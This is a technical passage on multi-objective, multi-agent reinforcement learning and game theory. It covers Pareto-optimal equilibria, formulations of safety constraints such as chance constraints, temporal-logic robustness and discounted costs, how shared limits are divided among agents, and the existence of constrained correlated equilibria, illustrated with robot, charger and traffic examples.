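An equilibrium can exist and still be a poor result. A joint policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other joint policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A single decision-maker with an increasing utility function can always find a best choice among the Pareto-optimal ones. With several agents this no longer holds, as Mannion and Rădulescu, in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, found with a game of two actions each:

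| | Agent 2 left | Agent 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 left | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Agent 1 right | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Both agents again receive the same vector and value the averages. Each agent gives the first objective a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The researchers compared weighted sums with the Cobb-Douglas utility from economics, $p_1^{\,w} p_2^{\,1-w}$, by checking all pairs of weights and all joint policies in steps of about 0.01. At least one equilibrium was always Pareto-optimal with weighted sums, but with the Cobb-Douglas utility, some pairs of weights had equilibria of which none was Pareto-optimal.

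A grid search can miss equilibria, and Mannion and Rădulescu left a proof to future work, but one case can be checked by hand. In this case, Agent 1's weight is 0, so it values only the second objective, and Agent 2's weight is 0.58. The only equilibrium has Agent 1 always going right and Agent 2 going left 45% of the time, for an average of (1.45, 2.10). If Agent 1 went left 20% of the time and Agent 2 went left 38% of the time, the average would be (1.456, 2.116), which is better on both objectives by less than 1%. But the agents would not stay there, because Agent 1 would do better still by going back to always choosing right.

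Learning agents lost much more when their preferences were directly opposed. If Agent 1 values only the first objective and Agent 2 only the second, Agent 2 always goes right and Agent 1 gets 1 whatever it does. Agent 1 could raise the second objective from 2 to 3 by also going right, and would still get 1, but the pair never reached (1, 3) in 100 training runs.

An operator who designs both agents can prevent this by giving them the same utility function. A joint policy that maximises this function is an equilibrium, and is also Pareto-optimal if every improvement increases their utility. The agents may still settle on a worse equilibrium, as the corridor robots can.

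However, agents on one team do not need the same weights while they learn. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) fixes one set of weights for the team and lets each agent learn its own. For every objective, the method estimates how much an agent's action helped compared with what the agent would usually have done, assuming the others acted the same. The agent combines these estimates using its own weights to update its policy. The method then checks how the new policy performs under the team's weights and adjusts the agent's weights accordingly. One robot could therefore focus on saving energy and another on finishing the task, if that served the team best.

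They tested this on four simulated tasks with two or three agents, where the objectives were task reward and low energy use. The best version covered more of the range of good trade-offs than any competing method, but it beat a version without learned weights by only 0.4% to 1.6%, and on one task the difference was well within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over fully independent learning came from centralised training and separate credit for each objective, before learned weights were added. The team's goal was also a weighted sum, and in the task where agents had to avoid collisions, avoiding them was part of the task reward. The method makes it easier to pursue a given trade-off, but does not guarantee safety.

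### How drivers combine safety and progress

A self-driving car has to deal with drivers whose utility functions nobody designed. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) tried to infer from drone recordings of traffic whether drivers weigh safety against progress or apply a threshold, and reported the results in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*. They built 1,667 two-player games from turns at a busy intersection, 2,441 from cars entering a roundabout and 288 from cars meeting pedestrians at a crosswalk. For each game, they looked for a weight or threshold that would make the driver's actual choice optimal.

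In their example, a driver waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. On a scale from −1 to 1, waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If $w$ is the weight on safety, waiting is the better choice when

$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \ \ge\ -0.9w + 1(1-w),$$

so any safety weight of at least 0.39 explains it.

In all three settings, every choice could be explained by some weight. If drivers are assumed to respond to each other as in a Nash equilibrium, a threshold explained 68% of choices at the intersection, 96.9% at the roundabout and 100% at the crosswalk. These results favour weighted sums less than they seem to, because the test is very easy for a weighted sum to pass. Whenever a choice is the best for safety alone or for progress alone, putting all the weight on that objective explains it. The estimated weights also clustered near the extremes,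 which Sarkar and colleagues interpret as drivers mostly attending to one objective at a time. Their method contributes to this clustering, because among the weights that fit, it picks the one that gives the chosen action the highest score, which for the waiting driver is a safety weight of 1.

The threshold rule also has a flaw. It scores an action by its safety if that is at or below the threshold, and by its progress otherwise, so it can compare one action's safety with another's progress. When the oncoming car slows down in the same example, waiting scores 0.8 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores 0.2 for safety and −0.5 for progress. With a threshold of 0.3, turning counts as 0.2 and waiting as 0.1, so the rule selects turning even though it is worse on both objectives. A rule that ranked every safe enough action above every unsafe one would avoid this error, and might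 have explained more of the intersection data.

The prediction test is more informative. Sarkar and colleagues used 80% of the games to learn how weights and thresholds vary with speed, manoeuvre and location, then predicted whether drivers in the other 20% would wait or go. They repeated this for 30 random splits. For every model of driver reasoning they tried, the learned values predicted better than equal weights on safety and progress. Weighted sums were more accurate at the intersection and the roundabout, and thresholds were more accurate at the crosswalk. They suggest that thresholds describe people better when people are being careful. Faster drivers tended to have lower safety weights and lower thresholds, so a car programmed with one fixed trade-off for all drivers will probably misjudge some of them.

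### Deciding what is an objective and what is a constraint

Any of these ranking rules could include safety as one more objective. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this for a single agent, because whether the learned policy is safe then depends on the chosen preference. They keep the safety limits as constraints and look for policies that are Pareto-optimal among the safe ones.

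Computing the ordinary Pareto-optimal policies and then deleting the unsafe ones would not give the same result, because an unsafe policy may beat a good safe one on every objective and so exclude it from the set. In the corridor, with return as the only objective, always going fast is the single best policy. Deleting it because it is unsafe leaves no policies, although the robots can earn 3.09 within the safety limit.

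The algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based driving program. It estimates rewards optimistically and safety costs pessimistically, and uses the cautious policy as often as needed to keep the expected cost within the limit. With high probability, no policy it runs during learning breaks a constraint. But the guarantee concerns expected cost, so a single run can exceed the limit. If no safe policy is known at the start, the algorithm may break the constraints by up to a fixed total while it searches for one.

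Designers can sort quantities into objectives and constraints by asking whether the operator would accept more of a harm in exchange for more reward. If enough extra reward would justify it, the harm belongs among the objectives, with a weight if the exchange rate is constant and a non-linear utility if it changes. If no reward would justify going beyond a certain level of harm, that level is a constraint. Some quantities need both. For example, a robot's energy use needs a constraint so that the battery doesn't run out in the corridor, and an objective because using less electricity is cheaper even when the battery is full.

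Strict priority is the better choice when the limit may be impossible to meet. If every available action leads to some collision, a constraint that forbids collisions rules them all out, while strict priority still selects the least harmful one. But when safe options exist, strict priority can enforce more safety than the operator needs, as in the corridor, where it gives up the extra 0.09 that the limit allows. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) combines the two, ranking each agent's goals by priority and treating collision avoidance as a shared constraint. The operator also has to specify whether a limit applies to the average or to every run. A limit on the average may be acceptable for near misses, but a rule against hitting pedestrians has to hold on every trip.

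## Writing down the safety and trustworthiness constraints

An operator who decides to limit near misses also has to choose what to count, over what period, and which agents must stay within the limit. These choices can matter more than the limit's numerical value, because the same value allows very different behaviour depending on how the limit is defined.

### Four kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint for a single agent. The main ones also work for a team if $\pi$ is the joint policy and $s_t$ the joint state. The most popular is the limit on expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$, which is the constraint on the corridor robots. It is popular partly because the cost has the same form as the reward, so algorithms that estimate one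 can also estimate the other.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a violation. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of safe states and $\delta$ the tolerated risk, it requires

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } t = 1,\dots,H\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

An *every-moment limit* allows no exceptions. At each step the cost must stay at or below a level $\xi$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad\text{for all } t.$$

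The fourth kind of constraint is a requirement in temporal logic, which can also cover order and deadlines, as in "stay out of the corridor until the other robot has left it". The trajectory $\tau$, which is the whole sequence of states in a run, must satisfy the requirement $\varphi$, either always or with a given probability.

To see how much the kind of constraint matters, suppose each robot trip now has a hundred meetings, and the operator allows an average of one near miss per trip. A "steady" policy has exactly one near miss on every trip. A "clustered" policy has none on 99 trips out of 100, and 100 on the remaining trip. Both policies average one near miss per trip, so both satisfy the constraint.

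| Limit | Steady policy | Clustered policy |
|---|---|---|
| On average, at most one near miss per trip | passes | passes |
| At most one near miss on any trip | passes | fails |
| At most 5% of trips with any near miss | fails | passes |
| No near miss at any moment | fails | fails |

Only the steady policy keeps to one near miss per trip, but the chance constraint in the third row rejects it and accepts the clustered policy. This choice would be sensible if a single near miss were enough to make a trip unacceptable, but a bad mistake if 100 in a row meant that something had gone badly wrong.

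An average limit can still guarantee a chance constraint if it is tight enough. The probability that a trip has any near misses is never higher than the expected number per trip, because every trip that has any adds at least one to the count. Limiting the expected number to 0.05 therefore keeps at least 95% of trips free of near misses. But it also rules out the clustered policy, which averages one near miss per trip even though 99% of its trips have none. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that a suitable cost can make an average limit imply a chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. They extend a single-agent training method to handle the chance constraint directly.

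The period over which the probability of a violation is measured also matters. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) requires two agents to keep a minimum distance with probability $1-\delta$ at each time step. If the risk is 1% per step, the chance that the agents come too close at least once in 100 steps is about 63% if the steps are independent, but could be as low as 1% if the violations all fall on the same 1% of trips.

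Wachi and colleagues turn a cap that applies to every trip, such as "at most one near miss on any trip", into a limit that applies at every moment by tracking the remaining budget. After one near miss, the budget is zero and the limit forbids any further near misses. In a team, though, each robot has to know how much of the budget the others have used.

### A score for requirements over time

*Signal temporal logic* is a temporal logic for measured quantities such as distances and speeds. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time window, and "until". Besides a verdict of true or false, it gives each trajectory a *robustness score* $\rho$, the margin by which the trajectory satisfies or violates the requirement. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the usual rules for a measured value $v$ and a threshold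 $\epsilon$:

$$\rho(v \ge \epsilon) = v-\epsilon, \qquad \rho(v \le \epsilon) = \epsilon - v,$$
$$\rho(\varphi_1 \text{ and } \varphi_2) = \min(\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)), \qquad \rho(\varphi_1 \text{ or } \varphi_2) = \max(\rho(\varphi_1),\rho(\varphi_2)).$$

As *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains, "always" works like a long chain of "and", so its score is the smallest margin in the window. "Eventually" works like a chain of "or", so its score is the largest margin.

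Suppose the robots must always stay at least 2 metres apart for four seconds, and Robot 1 must get within 1 metre of its destination at some point in that time.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between robots (m) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Margin on the gap | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Robot 1's distance to go (m) | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Margin on the distance | −7.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

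The smallest margin on the gap is 0.4 and the largest margin on the distance is 0.5. Both parts have to hold, so the score is the smaller of the two, 0.4. If the gap had shrunk to 1.7 metres after two seconds, the score would have been −0.3.

A score of 0.4 means the requirement would still hold if every distance in the table were wrong by any amount less than 0.4 metres. The true tolerance may be larger, because the score never exceeds the disturbance needed to change whether the requirement is met, as *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes. For example, "the gap is at least 2 metres or at most 2 metres" holds for every gap, but a gap of 2.1 metres scores only 0.1.

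The score depends on the units. If the gap were measured in centimetres, its smallest margin would be 40, and the distance to the destination would instead set the overall score, at 0.5. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) notes more generally that the robustness measure depends on which signals are measured. A designer who combines metres, seconds and degrees therefore has to put them on a common scale, much as with a weighted sum. The score also ignores duration. A gap of 1.7 metres scores −0.3 whether it lasts one second or the whole trip.

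The score can be used with different kinds of limit. *SafeDiSTL* turns it into a cost, $\max(0, -\rho)$, and limits the average cost per episode. A policy can therefore meet the constraint even if it sometimes violates a temporal formula that contains the word "always". With a budget of 0.1 metres, for example, the robots could come a metre too close in one episode out of ten.

### What a discounted cost guarantees

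Many learning algorithms weight the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, examined what a limit on such a cost guarantees. Their motivating case is a group of buildings that each manage their own energy use, but can together push the voltage on the local network out of range. Let $C(x)$ be positive when the joint state $x$ is unsafe, and zero or negative when it is safe. The standard approach enforces

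$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(x_t)\right] \le 0.$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so this constraint limits an average of $C$ that favours early steps. It guarantees safety only in expectation, so very safe moments can offset unsafe ones. If $C$ is 0.01 for 99% of the weighted time and −0.99 for the remaining 1%, the average is zero, and the system passes despite being unsafe nearly all the time.

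Tabas and colleagues' remedy is to change what the penalty counts. They replace $C(x)$ with a quantity that is $1-\delta$ when $C(x)$ reaches a chosen tolerance $\alpha$, and $-\delta$ otherwise. The same algorithm then guarantees that

$$\mathbb{P}\big(C(x) \ge \alpha\big) \le \delta,$$

where $x$ is a state drawn from the run with early steps more likely. A very safe moment now earns no more credit than a barely safe one.

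But this probability is a share of time, not the chance that a run ever leaves the safe set. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step has a weight of 0.01, so a system that is unsafe only at the first step of every run meets a limit of $\delta = 0.01$ even though every run includes a violation. A violation at step 300 counts only about a twentieth as much as one at the start. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly found that a high time-averaged probability of safety is necessary but not sufficient for a safe run, and showed how a tighter limit can guarantee safety up to a chosen time.

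The size of the correction follows from the weights. Any violation up to step $T$ adds at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$ to the discounted total, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any violation up to step } T) \le \frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)\gamma^T}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T=100$, the denominator is about 0.0037. To be sure that at most 1% of runs have a violation in that time, the designer would have to set $\delta$ to about 0.000037 rather than the naive choice of 0.01.

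Tabas and colleagues also give a penalty for the severity of violations, based on the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. In the near-miss example, the average over the worst 1% of trips is 1 near miss per trip under the steady policy and 100 under the clustered one. If the average amount by which $C$ exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$, the average of $C$ over the worst share $1-\beta$ is at most $\alpha + \delta/(1-\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the bound is 0.3. Early steps count for more here too.

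They tested both penalties on two simulated agents whose targets together lay outside the safe region, with five training runs per variant. The penalty that counts violations lowered their probability faster than the usual penalty did. In the severity test, the usual penalty kept risk low but made the agents overly cautious and reduced their reward. So the usual penalty wasn't dangerous in this small example, but it didn't control the risk the designer cared about.

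Tabas and colleagues want to limit the probability of breaking *any* of several constraints, but their method applies the penalty only when all of the constraints exceed their tolerances at once. It needs to be corrected to apply the penalty whenever at least one does.

### Which agents the limit binds

A limit may apply to each agent separately, to all agents jointly, or to only one agent. Unless the limit is shared, one agent is allowed to make another exceed it.

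Suppose the corridor robots follow their best independent policies, but the limit applies only to Robot 1, which carries glass. Robot 2 can raise the return from 3.09 to 3.41 by always going fast, which causes 0.71 near misses per trip. Robot 1 then has to slow down, and they end up at the pair $(1/2, 1)$, where the return is only 3, so both robots are worse off than when they started.

If the limit binds both robots, Robot 2 isn't allowed to make that change, and the best independent policies are a generalised Nash equilibrium. Every other pair exactly at the limit, from $(1/2, 1)$ to $(1, 1/2)$, is also an equilibrium, because each robot would gain by going fast more often but the limit forbids it. *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint* (Braouezec and Kiani, 2022) proves more generally that if all agents agree to respect everyone's limits, each equilibrium of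 the game with individual limits remains one, and new ones may appear, even if that game had none. Sharing the limits takes a binding agreement or a regulator, since Robot 2 has to treat protecting Robot 1's glass as its own duty.

*Constrained Games* (2009) concludes that a model is incomplete until it specifies how each player values other players meeting their constraints. It compares three such attitudes and finds that they lead to completely different equilibrium behaviour. A player's own limits can also become impossible to meet, as in dense traffic. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) handles this by turning these limits into penalties while keeping the shared constraint strict.

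A shared limit does not specify which agent should give way. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe two robots approaching a narrow corridor, one of them carrying an urgent package. Suppose the loaded robot loses 10 by waiting, the empty robot loses 2, and a collision brings penalties of 24 in total. If each robot bears 12 of the penalty, either one will wait if it expects the other to go. This gives two equilibria, and in the worse one the loaded robot waits. If the loaded robot bears only 4 and the empty one 20, the loaded robot does better by going whatever the other does, so the empty robot waits. The total penalty is the same and there is still no collision, but the loss from waiting is now certain to be 2, whereas before it could have been 10.

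Cao and colleagues prove a version of this for games with smooth, convex objectives and constraints. Changing the shares moves the agents to a different equilibrium with a different total reward, but the shared costs that were at their limits stay at those limits. They also let a team learn the shares during training.

Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, apply the same idea to a simulated human and robot carrying a 3-metre load. Both must keep the distance between them almost constant. When the human's share of the responsibility is 5%, the human walks straight to the goal and the robot takes a long way round. With equal shares, they split the effort more evenly, but when there is an obstacle, the human has to follow a path that Pustilnik and Borrelli doubt a person could reliably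 walk. The simulation also assumes that the human follows the equilibrium, which a real person may not do.

### Fairness, privacy and collusion

Constraints on conduct also need a measurable cost, but the measure is usually a weaker proxy for what people care about than distance in metres is for collisions.

For fairness, a common approach is to limit the gap between the average outcomes of two groups:

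$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[x_A] - \mathbb{E}[x_B]\,\big| \le \epsilon.$$

The delivery robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between two hospital wards meets this limit perfectly, although one ward or the other goes hungry every day. Limiting the average daily gap, $\mathbb{E}\big[|x_A - x_B|\big]$, would rule this out. Neither formula accounts for whether one ward has more patients, and a robot that delivers nothing to either ward satisfies both. Fairness also applies to how burdens are shared among the agents. Tabas and colleagues leave open how to handle the possibility that some agents may give up more than others to meet a system-wide constraint.

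For privacy, the standard measure is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It compares what an algorithm $M$ releases from two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one person's records. For every set of possible outputs $O$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(M(D) \in O\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, \mathbb{P}\big(M(D') \in O\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, including someone's data makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely. The privacy losses from repeated releases add up in the worst case, so a designer can cap the total $\epsilon$ across releases. A hundred releases at 0.1 each add up to 10, which protects very little because including someone's data could then make an output about 22,000 times more likely.

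The definition covers only the outputs that the designer includes in $M$. An agent's actions can reveal as much as its messages, for example when a household's electricity use shows that nobody is home. The definition also doesn't prevent an observer from guessing facts about one person from data on similar people. Tabas and colleagues use a blunter safeguard in their model of buildings, where agents don't communicate in real time, partly for privacy.

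For collusion, one measure compares the sellers' average profit $\bar{u}$ with what they would earn in a competitive equilibrium, $u^{N}$, and as a joint monopoly, $u^{M}$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{u}-u^{N}}{u^{M}-u^{N}}.$$

If each seller would earn a profit of 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, and actually earns 17, then $\Delta = 0.7$. The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues used this measure in a 2020 study of pricing algorithms. Computing it requires good estimates of demand and costs, which a regulator may lack. High profits can also have other causes, such as algorithms that have not yet learned to undercut each other. Calvano and his colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price and watched whether its rival retaliated. Retaliation is better evidence of collusion than high profit, but a limit on $\Delta$ alone doesn't capture it, because $\Delta$ doesn't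 measure how the agents would respond to a price cut.

### A checklist for choosing the limit

- Choose a quantity that someone can measure, and write down an example of bad behaviour that it would miss.
- If each harm is tolerable and harms simply add up, limit the expected total. Don't let the cost go below zero, or safe moments will pay for unsafe ones.
- If one violation spoils the whole run, use a chance constraint over the whole run and not a separate one for each step. If violations differ greatly in severity, also limit the average of the worst cases.
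- Use an every-moment limit only if the agents always have an action that meets it. Otherwise, specify what they should do when it can't be met.
- Use temporal logic when order or deadlines matter, and put the margins on a common scale before relying on the score.
- Decide which agents the limit binds. When they share it, give the larger share of the penalty to those who can give way most cheaply, unless that would be unfair to them.
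- Decide whether the limit also applies during training. Wachi and colleagues found that some methods aim for safety only once learning has finished.
- Work out the number from the harm that is acceptable overall. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day and may have one collision a year can accept a risk of about 1 in 365,000 per trip.
- Leave a margin for estimation errors. Mestres and colleagues show how large it has to be in their method, given the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs.
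- Check what a stricter limit would cost. Many operators would probably accept the loss of 0.09 per trip from banning near misses in the corridor.

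## Choosing what counts as a solution and checking that one exists

Objectives and limits rule out many joint policies but rarely leave just one, so an operator still has to decide what kind of solution to look for. The choice depends on how many agents the operator controls and on what keeps the others within the limits.

### Four possible targets

An operator who programs every agent can aim for the *best feasible team policy*, the joint policy with the highest return among those that meet the constraints. Under this policy, each robot in the corridor goes fast with probability 0.707, and their return is 3.09. When the agents share one objective, this policy is also a generalised Nash equilibrium, because any permitted change by one agent leads to another feasible joint policy, and none of those has a higher return. But the policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if every agent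 follows it.

An agent that knows nothing about the others can look for a *worst-case guarantee* instead. To stay within the limit whatever Robot 2 does, Robot 1 must go fast on at most half its trips. Its return is $(3-p) + q(3p-1)$, so at $p = 1/3$ the term with $q$ disappears and Robot 1 earns 2.67 whatever Robot 2 does. With any other $p$, some behaviour of Robot 2 would push the return below 2.67. The guaranteed return is less than the robots earn by both going slow, because Robot 1 is protecting itself against a partner that would lower its own return to lower Robot 1's, which makes more sense if Robot 2 is an intruder than if it is a colleague.

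The natural model for such opponents is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* (Altman, Sarkar and Solan) reduces one class of these games with side constraints to a linear program, which standard software solves well. The method requires that only one player's actions affect how the state changes. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different uncertainty, in which the agents do not fully know how their actions affect rewards and states.

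A generalised Nash equilibrium suits agents that have different owners or goals but all obey the limits. The corridor has many such equilibria, since the robots can both go slow, both go fast a third of the time, or choose any pair of strategies exactly at the limit.

If the agents can also see a shared signal, the operator can look for a *constrained correlated equilibrium*. The signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by disobeying in a way that keeps the constraints satisfied.

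| Target | Return in the corridor | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible team policy | 3.09 | both robots run the policies they were given |
| Worst-case guarantee for Robot 1 | 2.67 | nothing about Robot 2 |
| Generalised Nash equilibrium | 2.67 to 3.09 | both robots obey the limit and expect the same equilibrium |
| Constrained correlated equilibrium | up to 3.5, with the lamp | both robots obey the limit and see the signal |

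### Who carries the cost of a shared limit

A game can have so many generalised Nash equilibria that the concept hardly narrows the choice. Facchinei and Kanzow illustrate this with two agents who choose numbers $x$ and $y$. Agent 1 minimises $(x-1)^2$, Agent 2 minimises $(y-\tfrac12)^2$, and $x+y$ may not exceed 1. The agents could be two chargers with targets of one unit and half a unit of power, sharing a circuit that carries at most one unit.

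Each agent takes the smaller of what it wants and what the other leaves. Any point $(a, 1-a)$ with $a$ between 1/2 and 1 is an equilibrium, because neither agent has more than it wants and neither can take more without breaking the limit.

To compare these equilibria, put a price on exceeding the limit. An agent's *Lagrange multiplier* is the price per unit at which it would choose to stop exactly where it is. For Agent 1, this means that $(x-1)^2 + \lambda_1(x+y-1)$ has its minimum over $x$ at $x=a$. Setting the derivative to zero, and doing the same for Agent 2, gives

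$$\lambda_1 = 2(1-a), \qquad \lambda_2 = 2a-1.$$

| Equilibrium | Agent 1 gives up | Agent 2 gives up | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The agents give up half a unit in total at every equilibrium, but the definition of equilibrium does not determine how they split it. At (1, 0), Agent 2 gives up the entire half unit to keep the circuit safe. The multipliers are equal only at (3/4, 1/4), so it is the game's only *variational equilibrium*. Facchinei and Kanzow report a theorem that equal-multiplier equilibria and variational equilibria are the same when the feasible set is jointly convex, as it is here.

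They also give a test for a proposed point $z = (x,y)$. Write $\theta_i$ for the cost that agent $i$ minimises and $X$ for the set of feasible points. The test compares $z$ with every other feasible plan $w$, and each agent values only its own part of the change, as if the other agents stayed put:

$$V(z) = \max_{w \in X} \sum_i \big[\theta_i(z) - \theta_i(w_i, z_{-i})\big].$$

A feasible point is a variational equilibrium exactly when $V(z) = 0$. At (1, 0), moving to (3/4, 1/4) would raise Agent 1's cost by 1/16 and lower Agent 2's by 3/16. The total gain is 1/8, so (1, 0) is not a variational equilibrium.

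The equal-multiplier point has the lowest total cost here, 1/8 compared with 1/4 at either end, but only because neither agent's cost depends on what the other chooses. Equal multipliers don't guarantee that an equilibrium is fair or efficient in general. If a game's limits never bind, all the multipliers are zero, so every equilibrium meets the equal-multiplier condition, even a very wasteful one.

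The equal-multiplier point also depends on the units in which each agent measures its cost. Facchinei and Kanzow double Agent 2's cost, which changes neither its preferences nor the set of generalised Nash equilibria, but moves the variational one to (2/3, 1/3). If Agent 2 multiplies its cost by $k$, Agent 1 ends up with

$$a = \frac{2+k}{2+2k}.$$

With $k=10$, Agent 1 gets only 0.545, and Agent 2 gives up less than a twentieth of a unit. An operator who asks agents to report their costs and then computes this equilibrium therefore rewards exaggeration. Rosen's original definition made the choice explicit by giving each agent a weight. Every equilibrium strictly between the two ends has equal multipliers for some choice of weights, so the operator still has to decide how much each agent's losses count.

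The same calculation in the corridor gives multipliers of $3 - 1/q$ for Robot 1 and $3 - 1/p$ for Robot 2 along the limit. They are equal when $p = q$, which selects the best independent policies, where both multipliers are 1.59. The theorem does not cover this case because the corridor's feasible set is not jointly convex.

Continuous ranges of equilibria are normal when agents share a limit. Facchinei and Kanzow report that if a shared limit binds two agents at an equilibrium and both have positive multipliers, there are other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, even in a very well-behaved game. An operator who wants predictable behaviour has to choose one equilibrium, because otherwise each agent may act on a different one.

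### What has to keep the agents within the limit

In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by a change that respects the constraints, but an agent might still gain by breaking them. At (3/4, 1/4), Agent 1 would like to take a full unit, and nothing in its objective stops it. In *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) list the usual reasons agents might stay within the constraints: they have an agreement, they restrain themselves, or an outside body such as a regulator enforces the limit. Like most of the mathematical work, the paper does not pursue the question further.

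Restraint by each agent may not be enough to keep them within a shared limit. Suppose both chargers start at zero and, in every round, each takes the best amount that the other's last choice would permit. They first take 1 and 1/2, which overloads the circuit, then drop to 1/2 and 0. Next they return to 1 and 1/2, and the cycle repeats forever. Both obey the rule as they understand it, but together they exceed the limit in every other round.

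Taking turns avoids the overload, but whoever moves first gets everything it wants. The agents end at (1, 0) if Agent 1 starts and at (1/2, 1/2) if Agent 2 starts.

A fine can replace the assumption that agents obey the limit. Suppose each agent pays $f$ for every unit by which the total exceeds 1. Both agents stay at $(a, 1-a)$ only if $f$ is at least the larger of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. This requires a fine of 1 at either end of the range, but only 1/2 at (3/4, 1/4), so the limit is easiest to enforce when the agents share the burden equally. A fine of exactly 1/2 also makes (3/4, 1/4) the only equilibrium, whereas a higher fine allows others. A fixed fine works here because each agent's loss grows faster the more it gives up. This is not true in the corridor example, where the robots jump from one extreme to the other.

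If the fine is too low, the equilibrium no longer holds. With $f = 0.2$, Agent 1 takes 0.9 and Agent 2 takes 0.4, which together exceed the limit by 0.3. An inspector who notices only half of violations has to double the fine to get the same effect. Before relying on a generalised Nash equilibrium, an operator should work out what each agent would gain by breaking the limit and check that the expected penalty is larger.

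### Following a shared signal

The same assumption can make a constrained correlated equilibrium look more stable than it is. Boufous and colleagues use the game of Chicken, in which each driver can be peaceful or aggressive:

| | Driver 2 peaceful | Driver 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 peaceful | (8, 8) | (3, 10) |
| Driver 1 aggressive | (10, 3) | (0, 0) |

Without a constraint, "both peaceful" is not an equilibrium, because a driver who turns aggressive gets 10 instead of 8. If the drivers' expected payoffs must add up to at least 14, neither driver can turn aggressive, because that would reduce the total from 16 to 13. "Both peaceful" then becomes a constrained correlated equilibrium. It gives each driver 8, whereas no ordinary correlated equilibrium gives both drivers more than 7.14.

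This fails if a driver can randomise privately. If Driver 1 is aggressive two thirds of the time, the expected total is exactly 14, which the constraint permits, and Driver 1's payoff rises to 9.33. Boufous and colleagues prove that letting agents randomise privately never adds equilibria of this kind, and they give an example in which it removes one.

The problem affects any limit on an average that the agents meet with room to spare. An agent that would gain by disobeying can disobey occasionally, keep some of the gain and stay within the limit. So with private coins, any equilibrium that is not an ordinary correlated equilibrium must lie exactly at a limit.

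Constraints also make an equilibrium harder to check. Checking each agent's response to one recommendation at a time is enough to verify an ordinary correlated equilibrium. Boufous and colleagues found that this no longer works with constraints, because a change to one response may be feasible only if another response changes too.

Suppose, for example, that Chicken is played with a minimum total payoff of 12. The signal recommends "both peaceful" 82% of the time and tells each driver to be the only aggressive one 9% of the time. A driver who always turns aggressive when told to be peaceful brings the total down to 11.83, below the minimum. A driver who stays peaceful when told to be aggressive lowers its own payoff. But a driver who does both, reversing every recommendation, keeps the total at 12.10 and raises its own payoff from 7.73 to 8.92. A learning method that tests a change to only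 one response at a time would miss this profitable deviation.

### When an equilibrium exists

The easiest case is when an ordinary correlated equilibrium meets the constraints, because Boufous and colleagues prove that it is then a constrained equilibrium too. If none meets them, a constrained equilibrium may not exist. Boufous and colleagues show this with a game in which each player has two actions and the players must settle on one definite outcome. From each of the four outcomes, one player gains by moving to another, and these moves form a cycle.

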